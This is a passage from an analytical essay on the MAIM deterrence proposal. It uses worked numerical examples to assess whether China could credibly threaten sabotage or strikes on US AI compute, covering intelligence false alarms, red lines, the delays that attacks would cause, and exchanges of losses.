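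Better spying can make a conflict more likely. The access a rival needs to monitor a training run may also let it steal the model or tamper with it, so a lab that discovers an intruder cannot be sure whether the intruder meant to watch, steal or sabotage. Arnold expects states to respond with secrecy, counterespionage and false information that understates their progress, which would make the remaining intelligence less reliable. Barnett and Scher write that deterrence by sabotage would require security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let rival governments see in. Even accurate intelligence could be dangerous if it arrived late. A government that learned its rival was weeks from a breakthrough would have little time to negotiate, and the rival, knowing this, might strike first.

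### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

A state watching its rival can act on a false alarm or miss a real advance. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and the United States attacks because it mistakes this for a superintelligence project. In another, the United States overlooks a new model design and does nothing until China is already dominant.

False alarms are likely to be common even with good intelligence, because few projects will be close to a dangerous threshold. Suppose a state assesses 1,000 suspected projects, of which 50 are close, and its intelligence service flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It would flag 40 projects that are close and 95 that are not.

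| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the threshold | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not close | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged projects are dangerous, so a leader who acts on a flag will be wrong about 70% of the time. The service still looks accurate when dangerous and harmless projects are considered separately.

This changes the execution condition. If delaying a harmless project is worth nothing, the trailing state should attack only when

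q × s × B > C

where q is the chance that the project is dangerous. The conventional strike in the opening example had an expected benefit of 48 and a cost of 30, so it now needs a q of at least 63%. After one flag, the expected benefit is only about 14.

A second warning from an independent, equally accurate source would raise q to 77% and the expected benefit to 37, enough to justify the strike. But only 64% of dangerous projects would set off both warnings, and waiting for the second would take time. Real sources are also seldom independent. For example, a customs record and a satellite image may both reflect the same purchase of chips.

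Mistakes affect the leader's decision too, because false alarms raise r₀, the chance that it will be attacked even if it stops. If the trailing state strikes after two flags, r is 64% and r₀ is 1%. With the earlier harm of 70, the leader stands to lose (0.64 − 0.01) × 70 = 44 by going on, slightly more than its gain of 40. A policy of striking after one flag would raise that loss to (0.8 − 0.1) × 70 = 49 if the leader believed the threat, but it has no reason to, because one flag doesn't justify a strike.

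Successful deterrence also makes warnings less reliable. If it cut the share of dangerous projects from 5% to 1%, even two flags would mean only a 39% chance of danger, and the strike would no longer be worthwhile. Greater fear lowers the threshold for attacking. If Chinese leaders valued the delay at 300 instead of 80, they would attack at any q above 17%, and a single flag would be enough. A government that expects to lose its independence may therefore attack on evidence that is usually wrong.

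Dan Hendrycks, one of MAIM's authors, and Adam Khoja answer Arnold in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) by arguing that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted MAIM. That is a reasonable defense of the proposal, but it doesn't make the threat more credible, because the trailing state still has to decide whether to trust a warning about its rival's progress.

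### Why AI progress has no natural red line

AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event that both sides recognize. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point in a steady American advance China would be expected to respond.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which David Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting frontier AI development, draws on the wider literature on deterrence to set seven conditions for success:

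1. The rival cannot do the dangerous thing without crossing the line.
2. The threatening state can detect a crossing.
3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. It has the means to carry out its threat.
5. It has the will to do so, despite the cost to itself.
6. The threatened harm exceeds what the rival would gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

Conditions 4 and 5 correspond roughly to the execution condition, and 6 and 7 to the restraint condition. Abecassis considers MAIM's main weakness to be the lack of a line that meets the first three conditions. Such a line is hard to find partly because AI capabilities are general. A company that trains a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research, whether or not it meant to. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they keep finding ways to improve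 it after training. A foreign government has to judge the model's capabilities with less information than its developers have.

A leader can exploit this by advancing in steps too small to justify a response, a tactic often called salami slicing. In the conventional strike example, suppose the trailing state is sure of what it sees. Preventing the whole advance is worth 80 and the attack has a 60% chance of success, so the expected benefit is 48, more than the 30 the state would lose by attacking. If the leader divides the advance into two equal steps, preventing either one is worth 40, and the expected benefit falls to 24. The trailing state therefore tolerates each step, although it would have attacked to prevent both at once. A government that looked further ahead might strike at the first step, but only if it were confident that the second was coming and that an attack now would stop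 it.

### How the proposed lines hold up in 2026

A limit on the size of training runs at least gives both sides a specific number. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed international agreements that would ban runs above a set number of arithmetic operations, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ depending on the proposal. Two of them would also cap the speed of a computing system, at 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations per second. These limits were designed for treaties with inspections, but a trailing state could use the same numbers in a threat.

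Most of these limits look low compared with existing data centers. Epoch AI puts Horinger's peak speed at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, above both speed caps. Training never reaches peak speed and often uses slower, more precise arithmetic, so the times below are for an assumed fifth of that peak. Colossus 2's speed is scaled up from Horinger's, using an estimate that Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

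| Site | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, near the limit of satellite detection | About a month | About 8 years |
| Horinger | Under 4 days | About a year |
| Colossus 2 | About 6 hours | Under 4 weeks |

A limit of 10²⁵ would be nearly impossible to police from outside, because a site small enough to escape notice could exceed it in a month. At 10²⁷, the sites that could exceed the limit quickly are easy to see, but the United States already has one that could do so in weeks. Demanding that American companies stay below that limit would be compellence, since they would have to leave existing capacity unused. China could set a higher limit to restrain only future runs, but American labs could then stop just short of it or make better use of smaller runs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to keep reducing the compute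 that dangerous capabilities require, so any fixed limit would gradually become less effective.

Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with full autonomy. This is much closer to the danger than a count of operations, and they say most leading AI companies plan to do it. They distinguish it from research in which AI assists people, but companies already rely on coding agents and can hand over more of the work each month. If people still approved the final experiments, a company could deny that its research was fully autonomous even if AI did nearly everything else. China would need a source inside the lab to know how much those approvals mattered.

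Abecassis also thinks this line comes too late. The threatening state has to detect the recursion, decide what to do and act before the leader gains a decisive advantage, and Abecassis fears the leader could gain it too quickly for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If it took six months, and China needed two months to notice the recursion and two more to confirm it, China would have two months left for warnings and an attack. If it took six weeks, the leader would have superintelligence before China noticed the recursion.

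Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers. Outsiders can see both, and a line at either would leave years to respond. But lines that are easier to observe tend to reveal less about whether a project is dangerous. The same data centers run ordinary commercial services, so a threat against all of them would mostly target harmless activity. Complying would also require the United States to abandon an industry, which raises G and makes defiance more likely.

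Under the MAIM proposal, states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would make later lines easier to monitor. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs a line it can monitor to make the threat, and it needs the inspections to monitor the line. Hendrycks and Khoja see a gradual process in which states begin with spying and their existing means of sabotage and move toward verification. That is more plausible if the early threats concern something visible, such as construction, but such threats have the drawbacks of any early line.

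### Whether a vague line can still deter

Deterrence does not always need an exact line. Delaney points out that nobody has specified what a Russian aircraft or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of cyberattacks on the American power grid. US generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive attack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently," and no rival has tested this by taking the grid down.

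A vague line can work better than a clear one against small steps, because a leader that knows where the line is can safely advance up to it. If it does not know, every step carries some risk. Suppose the leader divides a gain of 40 into ten steps worth 4 each, and it would lose 70 from a strike. It should stop if it thinks each step has more than about a 6% chance of provoking a strike.

It is hard to give the leader a reason to believe in that 6%. The trailing state would lose 30 by striking, which makes no sense as a response to one-tenth of an advance. The comparison with aircraft and power grids is also imperfect, because both governments can recognize an incursion or a blackout. An American lab that automates a little more of its research may not realize that China would regard this as a provocation.

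Delaney, like Hendrycks and Khoja, suggests that the trailing state can show where its limits are by responding early and mildly. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, leaving time to negotiate before anything worse. A response with small downsides is much easier to justify than a missile strike. If preventing one of the ten steps is worth 8 to China, sabotage with a 50% chance of success has an expected benefit of 4, which outweighs a downside of 2, provided China is sure of what it has seen.

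But mild sabotage is a poor way to tell a rival where the line is. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can work even if the victim doesn't know who attacked it, because the risk of losing a project is itself a deterrent. To learn where China's line is, however, American officials would have to know that China was responsible and which activity had prompted the attack. A ruined training run might look like a software fault, or like the routine sabotage that Abecassis has seen both sides practice in tabletop exercises while their AI projects continued. Beijing could explain the attack privately to Washington, but it would then be admitting that it had attacked an American company and helping the company find the weakness it had used.

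## Estimating what sabotage or attack would achieve

Even if China detected a dangerous American project in time, its threat would have little credibility unless an attack could set the project back. Assessing this requires estimating two terms in the execution condition, the chance that the attack works (s) and the value of the resulting delay (B).

### The MAIM proposal

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that AI projects are much easier to sabotage than to protect. A frontier project depends on many chips in a few places, and on the electricity, cooling, software and staff that keep them working. The defender has to guard all of these, because a saboteur can attack any of them. The data centers are large, expensive and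 exposed, and would take a long time to replace.

A leader could bury its data centers or otherwise harden them, but the proposal describes this as slow and costly. In a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), opening a year late costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would lose over $5 billion, not counting the cost of burying it. A company would hesitate at that price, but a government might accept it if it expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power. For a government, the year's delay is the bigger obstacle, because it is longer than the present American lead.

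The proposal ranks possible responses on an escalation ladder. States begin by spying on each other's projects, then move to covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then to open cyberattacks, and then to physical strikes on data centers. The last step is broader hostilities, which MIRI describes as ultimately threatening assets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will sabotage any rival that seems about to dominate, and they say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. They also recommend that governments make this arrangement stable, for example by agreeing on the escalation ladder in advance and building data centers far from cities. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred the prediction and the recommendation. In a reply under their article, a contributor to the proposal conceded that it could have been clearer.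 The contributor said that today's large projects are vulnerable and that states should keep them vulnerable as the technology changes, by agreeing to centralize their compute and not to harden it.

The prediction that rivals will sabotage each other's AI development could be right even if no country follows the advice to remain open to attack. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In the model, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both countries to sabotage each other. Following the advice would require more of the leader, which would have to leave its most valuable industry vulnerable for the sake of stability. Both the prediction and the advice also depend on sabotage delaying a rival long enough to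 be worthwhile.

### Targets and means

An escalation ladder ranks attacks by how provocative they are, which is a poor guide to how much they would achieve. Karl Mueller's chapter in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues instead sorts attacks by target and method. The targets are hardware and the infrastructure that supports it, including chip factories and power lines; the AI models themselves; and people, from researchers to investors. The methods include missiles, cyberattacks, assassination, coercive threats and information warfare.

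This typology covers possibilities that the MAIM ladder leaves out. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* mentions public opposition to data centers as an opening for foreign information operations. A campaign that held up a building permit for a year would delay a new data center about as much as a small strike would, with far less risk of war, but it would not affect data centers already running.

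Theft also has an uncertain place on the ladder. The contributor who replied to Wildeford and Delaney says stealing a model is arguably a form of maiming, because the threat to the trailing state is the gap between the two countries, and theft narrows it. China would gain more from stealing a model than from ruining it if it had enough chips to run the stolen copy.

An attack's severity may also not match its effect because of where the target is. Most of the advanced chips in American data centers are made in Taiwan. Destroying the factories there would not be an attack on American soil, but it could slow American AI far more than destroying a data center in Texas.

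### A model of strikes on compute

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how much longer the United States or China would take to reach superintelligence after losing much of its compute. It measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with how efficiently software uses it. For example, an algorithm that halves the computation a task requires doubles the effective compute of the same chips. The model sets a target for the AI that the attacker wants to prevent, and the delay is the extra time the defender takes to reach that target.

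The estimate takes the growth of world compute from a projection by the forecaster Romeo Dean, and the distribution of chips among countries and sites from Epoch AI's data. More compute speeds up software progress because researchers use chips to test ideas and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research themselves. Another model, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, estimates this effect. China starts with about 14% of world compute. Its share falls to 9% by the date of the attack, assuming the United States partly closes off legal imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips. Epoch AI's figure of about 10% is within that range.

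The model groups attacks into three scenarios:

- Minimal strikes hit either the largest data centers or the supply chain for chips. Destroying between 50% and 90% of existing compute has very little effect on when the defender reaches the target. Attacking the supply chain causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, because so few factories make or package the most advanced chips.
- Medium strikes hit data centers and the supply chain together. The longest possible delay hardly increases, but the attack stays effective until later in the race.
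- Maximal strikes do the same and then continue, destroying 90% of new compute every month. These cause the longest delays by far.

Overall, sabotage or attack would delay the defender by roughly one to five years. In the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produces a delay of more than three years. Even the smaller attacks involve dozens of targets, and each target may contain several buildings that the attacker has to destroy separately.

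### Why new construction washes out the damage

A simple calculation reproduces the pattern. Suppose the leader's stock of AI chips doubles every year without interference. An attack on data centers destroys 90% of the stock, and an attack on chip factories cuts new supply by 90%. The table shows the leader's stock afterward as a multiple of its stock just before the attack.

| Attack | At once | After one year | After three years |
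|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Data centers | 0.1 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Chip factories | 1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both, with 90% of new chips destroyed too | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

A leader that loses nine-tenths of its chips has more chips a year later than it had before the loss, even if it repairs no buildings, because the chips it had already planned to add that year outnumber the ones it lost. Its stock is about ten months behind schedule at that point and two months behind after three years.

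An attack on the chip factories has no effect at first, but after three years the leader has barely a fifth of the compute it had planned. Such an attack is therefore valuable if superintelligence is several years away, but much less so if it is six months away, because the leader already owns most of the chips it needs.

An attack would be most effective early, when the attacker's evidence of danger is weakest. Most of the world's compute has yet to be built, so attacking a handful of factories early prevents more of it than attacking many data centers later. But a government that attacked early would risk starting a war over a forecast. If Beijing waited until an American system had shown alarming abilities, it would be more certain of the danger but less able to delay it.

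This effect can keep the execution condition from ever being met. Suppose the conventional strike from the opening example, with s at 0.6 and a cost of 30, is worth 120 to China if it hits a truly dangerous project early and 50 if it hits one late. Suppose also that China puts the chance q that the project is dangerous at 30% early on and 90% later. The expected benefit is then 0.3 × 0.6 × 120 ≈ 22 for the early strike and 0.9 × 0.6 × 50 = 27 for the late one. Both are below the cost, so China never attacks. It would attack if it had the later evidence early on, because the expected benefit would then be 0.9 × 0.6 × 120 ≈ 65.

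### How much late attacks slow research

Software makes the timing problem worse, since destroying a chip does not erase what researchers learned with it. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would grow about a millionfold, or by six factors of ten, in the first year after AI took over a company's AI research. Losing 90% of the hardware would cut effective compute by one factor of ten. If software kept improving at that pace, the company would make up the loss in two months.

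It probably could not keep that pace, because automated researchers run on the same chips. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates how far a tenfold cut in a company's research compute would slow takeoff, the period of rapid AI self-improvement. Its median estimate is six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to eight, so a takeoff that would have lasted one year would last six. The calculation assumes that the company cuts its experiments, automated researchers and final training runs in proportion. Parrack's estimate of the returns to compute, extended to a tenfold difference, implies a smaller slowdown of about 3.3 times.

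Losing nine-tenths of its compute late in the race might delay the leader by anywhere from two months to five years. The five-year figure assumes that the leader stays at a tenth of its former compute throughout, even though the leader would keep adding chips. The delay model's three-year limit is plausible if the attacker also destroys the chip factories, but it rests on estimates of a kind of research that nobody has yet observed at full speed.

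### Concentrating, dispersing and hardening compute

After an attack, the leader would still control many chips that its top AI company had not been using for research. The delay model assumes the government could give that company 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of all later additions, and that the company would then stop serving customers and use everything for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium strike.

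Suppose, for example, that the leading company begins with a fifth of the country's compute and uses 63% of it for research, the model's starting assumption. Its research compute is then 12.6% of the national total. If an attack destroys 90% of the country's compute and the government gives the company nine-tenths of what survives, its research project has 9% of the original total. The project has lost only 29% of its compute.

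If the attacker destroyed only chip factories, the same policy would give the project about seven times its original research compute. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could have this result if it alarmed the US government into taking over the industry. The blockade would then speed up the project China feared, at least until the lack of new chips slowed it down.

These figures overstate how useful the pooled chips would be. The chips would be of different types and in different places, which is a bigger problem for training one large model than for running many separate experiments. The government would also be taking computing power from banks, hospitals and every company that had built its products on AI. A strike followed by this kind of pooling would harm the economy badly and the research much less, so it would work more as punishment than as denial. That weakens MAIM, which relies mainly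 on denial.

Leaders can also prepare for an attack, but at present they are mostly making themselves easier to hit. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, describes huge campuses that American companies are developing, including an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana. They warn that a large share of the economy could come to depend on a few dozen such places. Companies build this way because it makes power, permits and communication between chips easier to arrange.

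Dispersing the work would be less convenient, but that disadvantage is likely to shrink. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that better algorithms, better hardware and methods for training one model across distant sites will at some point make big data centers unnecessary for frontier work. A rival threatening sabotage would then lose its most obvious targets. The paper also notes that governments would probably tighten physical security and cybersecurity around important projects as the stakes rose. The first serious attack would speed up these changes, since a leader that had lost data centers would have strong reason to disperse and fortify its facilities and put its research under military protection.

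### What the delay model leaves out

The model's most important assumption is that the defender keeps racing, with its government paying whatever is necessary to stay on the original construction schedule, even under attack. A real attack would frighten investors and insurers, and private construction might stop. The government could replace the lost private funding, and might be more willing to do so because an enemy had considered the industry important enough to bomb. But it might instead decide that the race had become too dangerous and offer terms. Calculations about chips cannot predict this political choice, which could make the delay much longer than five years.

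Shortages could also slow the leader down. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), even small shortages of copper or transformer steel can delay data centers by years. The arithmetic above assumes that planned construction continues, though not that the leader repairs anything quickly. If the attack also interrupted supplies of electrical equipment, the leader might have plenty of new chips but no way to power them.

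The model counts only the loss of compute, so it leaves out the researchers and AI models that Mueller lists as possible targets. Attacks on researchers might slow software progress in a way that attacks on buildings cannot, but they would mean killing or kidnapping civilians, which carries a higher risk of war. Stealing an AI model would help the attacker catch up without delaying the defender. A strike could also cut power to the chips without damaging them. The defender could then move or reconnect them, and the delay would depend on how fast it found electricity.

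Another assumption is that software progresses quickly. If AI did little to speed up AI research, hardware would matter more and strikes would delay the leader for longer. The lead would also be less threatening, because the trailing state's worst fears depend on AI rapidly improving itself. Strikes therefore delay the leader least when China would have the strongest motive to launch them.

Most important for s, the model assumes that an attacker eliminates 90% of American compute and estimates what would follow, leaving open whether China could do it. Its author thinks a Chinese first strike would be almost infeasible, because China would have to hit many more targets than the United States would and is much less able to project force overseas. Even before any American counterstrike, the attack would also hurt Chinese AI, since China still depends on Nvidia chips made in the factories it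 would be destroying.

Iran's attacks in 2026 show that data centers are easy to damage at close range. Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, report that Iranian strikes hit three Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, disrupting banks and payment platforms, and that a later attack damaged an Oracle site in Dubai. Iran never carried out its threatened strike on the $30 billion Stargate site, according to Help Net Security. The attacks disrupted cloud services in countries within reach of Iranian drones and missiles, which is little evidence of whether an attacker could stop a training project in Tennessee. Vogt and Kollars think that placing data centers inside a large country protects them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks.

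If China took the lead, the United States would have fewer sites to hit than China would in the reverse case, and better means of reaching them, so s would be higher. A nuclear power with no AI industry of its own would face a harder problem than either country, because stopping one country's project would help the other's. It might threaten both projects, hoping to gain time to negotiate.

### What is known about the lower steps

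No comparable estimate exists for spying, covert sabotage or cyberattack, although these are the responses China could most easily justify. The delay model covers only physical strikes, and its author says nobody knows how efficiently the lower steps would deter a rival. Non-physical methods are harder to attribute and, as Help Net Security points out, can reach a data center's cooling, power controls and supply chain, but there is much less evidence about how long the damage would last.

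AI developers save copies of a model throughout training, so if sabotage causes a crash that they notice immediately, they lose only the work done since the last good copy. Sabotage that goes unnoticed for months can waste much more work, and once engineers suspect it, they may also have to recheck work that was sound. But the attacker has to keep the sabotage hidden all that time and may have trouble learning whether it worked.

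Cyber access tends to work only once, because the victim then repairs the flaw. After several incidents, American companies could disconnect their most sensitive computers from outside networks and vet their employees more strictly, which would make later attacks harder.

Suppose a successful attack delays the leader by two months, the first attempt has a 50% chance of working, and each attempt halves the chance for the next one. The expected number of successes is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which never exceeds one. China could therefore expect to delay the leader by no more than two months in total, however many times it tried, which is well short of the present gap of six to nine months. If China kept its access after each attack and the chance stayed at 50%, six attempts would produce an expected delay of six months.

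Each attack made as a signal may use up access that a trailing state would need in an emergency. This is a problem for the proposal, shared by Delaney and MAIM's defenders, that the state should use early, mild sabotage to show what it will not tolerate. But if the state holds its access back, the leader has to guess where the limits are, and the company may fix the flaw by chance before the state can use it. Better AI could help the state replace lost access by finding new flaws faster, but it would also help defenders find them, and the leader has the better AI.

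### What a few years of delay are worth

Large physical attacks have a low s if success means stopping the project. Suppose China had to destroy 36 sites and had an independent 95% chance at each. It would expect to destroy about 34, but its chance of destroying all of them would be 0.95³⁶, or 16%. The surviving compute matters more than its share of the total would suggest, because the government can direct nearly all of it to the research project. An attack that leaves 10% of the chips therefore leaves the project twice as much compute as one that leaves 5%.

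B falls too, because the attack only postpones the danger. The opening example valued preventing the American advance at 80. If that means preventing it forever, and China discounts the future at 10% a year, a three-year delay is worth 80 × (1 − 0.9³), or about 22, and a five-year delay about 33. Even with s at 0.6, the expected benefits are 13 and 20, well below the cost of 30, so the strike in that example no longer meets the execution condition.

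A delay helps China more if it can use the time to catch up, but its shortage of compute makes that difficult. Suppose the United States would reach superintelligence one year after fully automating its AI research, and China automates its own research nine months after the United States does. With a tenth of the compute and a takeoff six times slower, China would reach superintelligence 6.75 years after the United States automated its research. A strike that delayed the United States by three years would postpone its success to year four, still 2.75 years ahead of China.

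The result changes if the better comparison is between leading companies, where the American compute advantage is about 3.5 to one. The same estimate then implies that China's takeoff would be about 2.7 times slower and would finish after roughly 3.4 years. A three-year American delay would let China win by several months, but a one-year delay would not. These figures assume that China's compute ratio stays constant and, generously to China, that the conflict leaves its data centers and chip supply undamaged.

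A delay's value to China depends on the conditions that follow the strike as well as on the delay's length. Before a strike, China might hope that a dominant United States would treat it with restraint. Afterward, the United States would have new evidence that China was an enemy, a better-protected AI project and more reason to use any advantage it gained. A delay of one to three years would have a high B mainly if China could use it to secure something more durable, such as parity or an enforceable limit on both sides' AI.

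## Working out which exchanges of losses the trailing state can afford

If China attacked American data centers, the United States would attack something in return. China therefore has to judge where both countries would stand after the American reply, because an attack could delay the United States and still leave China further behind.

### The exchange rule

Suppose the leading state has L units of compute and loses x, while the trailing state has T and loses y. The leader's advantage is L/T before the exchange and (L − x)/(T − y) after it. The trailing state gains ground if

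(L − x)/(T − y) < L/T

Multiplying out gives LT − Tx < LT − Ly. The LT terms cancel, which leaves Tx > Ly, or

x/L > y/T

An exchange of losses improves the trailing state's relative position only if the leader loses a larger share of its compute. If both lose the same number of units, the trailing state loses the larger share because it had less to begin with.

The table uses L = 75 and T = 14, roughly the American and Chinese percentages of world AI compute in 2025.

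| Exchange | Leader keeps | Trailing state keeps | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 14 | 5.4 to 1 |
| Each loses 10 units | 65 | 4 | 16 to 1 |
| Each loses half | 37.5 | 7 | 5.4 to 1 |
| Leader loses 30, trailing state loses 5 | 45 | 9 | 5 to 1 |
| Leader loses 90%, trailing state loses nothing | 7.5 | 14 | 0.5 to 1 |

If each side lost 10 units, the American advantage would triple. To keep the ratio between them unchanged, China would have to destroy 5.4 American units for each one it lost. At the late-2026 shares of 72 for the United States and 10 for China, it would have to destroy 7.2, and losing 10 units would leave it with nothing. As China falls further behind, it has more reason to attack but is less able to absorb the losses from an exchange.

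China pulls ahead only in the last row, where the United States doesn't reply, and its lead wouldn't last. If both countries had planned to double their compute every year and still added the planned chips, the United States would lead again by 2.9 to one after a year and 4.8 to one after three.

National totals also don't show how much more compute each government could move into its leading project. Suppose the leading American company uses 12.6% of the country's compute for research, as the delay model assumes, while China already has 45% of its own in one project. The American project then has 9.5 units and the Chinese one 6.3, an advantage of only 1.5 to one. Now suppose each country loses half its compute and gives its project 90% of what survives. The American project grows to 34 units and the Chinese one stays at 6.3, so the advantage rises to 5.4 to one. Although both countries lose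 the same share of their compute, the exchange would provoke the United States into using compute that it had left to ordinary business.

### When time alone is worth buying

If China and the United States each lose half their compute, China will have fought a conflict and still be as far behind as before, though both countries will reach superintelligence later. Whether that delay is worth anything to China depends on what it expects to happen in the meantime.

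Delay is most valuable when the leader is close to an advance that the trailing state could never reverse. A government that expects to lose its independence next year would give up a great deal for two more years, even if it had no plan for using them. But strikes on compute cause the least delay at that stage.

A delay is also valuable if the two sides might use it to reach an agreement. Suppose a deal that limited both countries would be worth 60 to China, and a three-year delay would raise the chance of getting one from 10% to 40%. The delay would then add 18 to China's expected payoff. But if the attack made Americans unwilling to negotiate and the chance stayed at 10%, the delay would add none of this value.

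A state that places little value on its own AI can accept exchanges that would be too damaging for a competitor. Suppose an attack has an expected benefit of 20, and the reply would do 12 worth of damage to the attacker's armed forces and economy and 15 to its AI industry. The total loss of 27 exceeds the benefit, so the attacker should hold back. If it had no AI industry, it would lose only 12 and should attack. China is moving away from that position because its "AI Plus" plan is spreading AI through the economy. An American reply would do more harm as Chinese factories and hospitals come to rely more on computing power.

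### Trading compute for compute

China would have trouble starting this exchange by force. Its conventional missiles can reach American bases in the western Pacific, but its missiles for hitting the continental United States carry nuclear warheads. The Pentagon's 2023 report on Chinese military power said that China might be exploring conventionally armed intercontinental missiles. Even if China now has some, American officials watching a launch might not know whether the warhead was nuclear.

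The United States has bombers and submarines that could reach data centers in China, and it would have fewer large sites to hit. If China centralizes its chips, as Harithas expects in his CSIS paper, a single successful strike could destroy a larger share of its compute (y/T). China could reduce the danger by spreading the work out, and CSIS cites reports that Chinese developers already train models across several data centers. Harithas also suggests China could hide large clusters in places that already use a lot of electricity, such as aluminum smelters.

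China's losses would also be harder to replace. Harithas projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025. About 2.7 million, or 58%, would be Nvidia chips modified for the Chinese market, including 790,000 of two models that the United States banned from export in 2023. An American company that lost its chips could order more from Nvidia, but a Chinese company would have to smuggle in replacements or wait for Huawei to supply them. If each side lost half its compute, China would probably take longer to recover, so the ratio would get worse for China over time.

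A threat to destroy American data centers by conventional force is therefore hard to believe, and China could not bear the resulting exchange if it carried the threat out. Cyber sabotage is a more believable threat, because distance matters less and each side could keep its losses small. If a Chinese operation delayed an American lab by two months and the American reply delayed a Chinese lab by two months, the gap between them would stay the same, so China could bear the exchange but would gain little from it.

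Cyberattacks have seldom done lasting strategic damage. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer worries that AI agents could change this. If they do, the country with the best agents would probably benefit first, and in the main case that is the United States.

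### Cutting off chips from Taiwan

A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could pass the exchange rule, because China might lose a smaller share of its new supply of AI chips than the United States. The United States might lose 90%. China would lose its Nvidia chips, which also come from Taiwan, but it would still have Huawei's. In Harithas's projection, Huawei made about 41% of China's AI chips. If we use that figure as a rough guide, China would lose about 59% of its new supply.

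If both stocks had been on course to double every year, the American advantage would fall from 5.4 to one to 4.2 to one after one year, and to 2.4 to one after three. This calculation probably overstates China's position, because it counts Huawei's chips as equal to Nvidia's when they are weaker. New factories in Arizona will also reduce American dependence on Taiwan. Even so, it is clear enough that the United States has more to lose in this exchange.

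The American reply could cancel the gain. If the United States destroyed China's own chip factories and each country lost 90% of its new supply, the ratio would return to 5.4 to one. China would also suffer the other losses of a war over Taiwan, including much of its overseas trade.

China has large forces close to Taiwan and could impose a blockade without attacking American soil, so the threat is easier to believe than one against Texas. But it is a weak threat to make over AI, because Beijing claims the island for unrelated reasons and American restraint might not keep Taiwan safe. Suppose Washington sees a 30% chance of a blockade if it continues its AI program and a 20% chance if it stops. If a blockade would do 200 units of harm, stopping reduces the expected harm to the United States by only (0.3 − 0.2) × 200 = 20. That is half of what it would gain by continuing in the opening example,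 so the threat would not deter Washington even though a blockade would be devastating.

### Trading AI assets for something else

In *Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2019), the political scientists Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke examine how states use threats of one kind to prevent actions of another, such as threatening sanctions to deter a cyberattack or a missile deployment to deter a naval move. This can help a weaker state because it doesn't have to compete where its rival is strongest. China cannot easily reach Tennessee, but it could threaten American bases on Guam or Okinawa, ships in the South China Sea, or satellites.

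The trailing state could also retaliate against economic targets. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China could hurt American and allied AI ambitions through its control of critical raw materials, magnets and batteries. The damage would fall mainly on industrial robots, humanoids and other intelligent devices. Cutting off these supplies would therefore be a believable punishment but a poor way to stop a training run in an existing data center.

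China could choose where to start an exchange, but the United States could respond elsewhere. If China sank an American ship over an AI project, the United States could hit Chinese data centers, where the exchange rule favors the United States, or go after oil shipments or Chinese assets abroad. China's local advantage around Guam would help it only in the first attack, so it has to be able to bear losses wherever the United States decides to inflict them.

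The exchange rule does not apply when the losses are of different kinds, because they have no common unit. Suppose China wrecked a data center with a dozen people inside, and the United States responded by sinking a destroyer with 300 sailors aboard. Americans might consider this proportionate because the data center cost several times as much as the ship, but China would compare the number of deaths. Each government could sincerely believe that the other had escalated, and each would feel justified in doing more.

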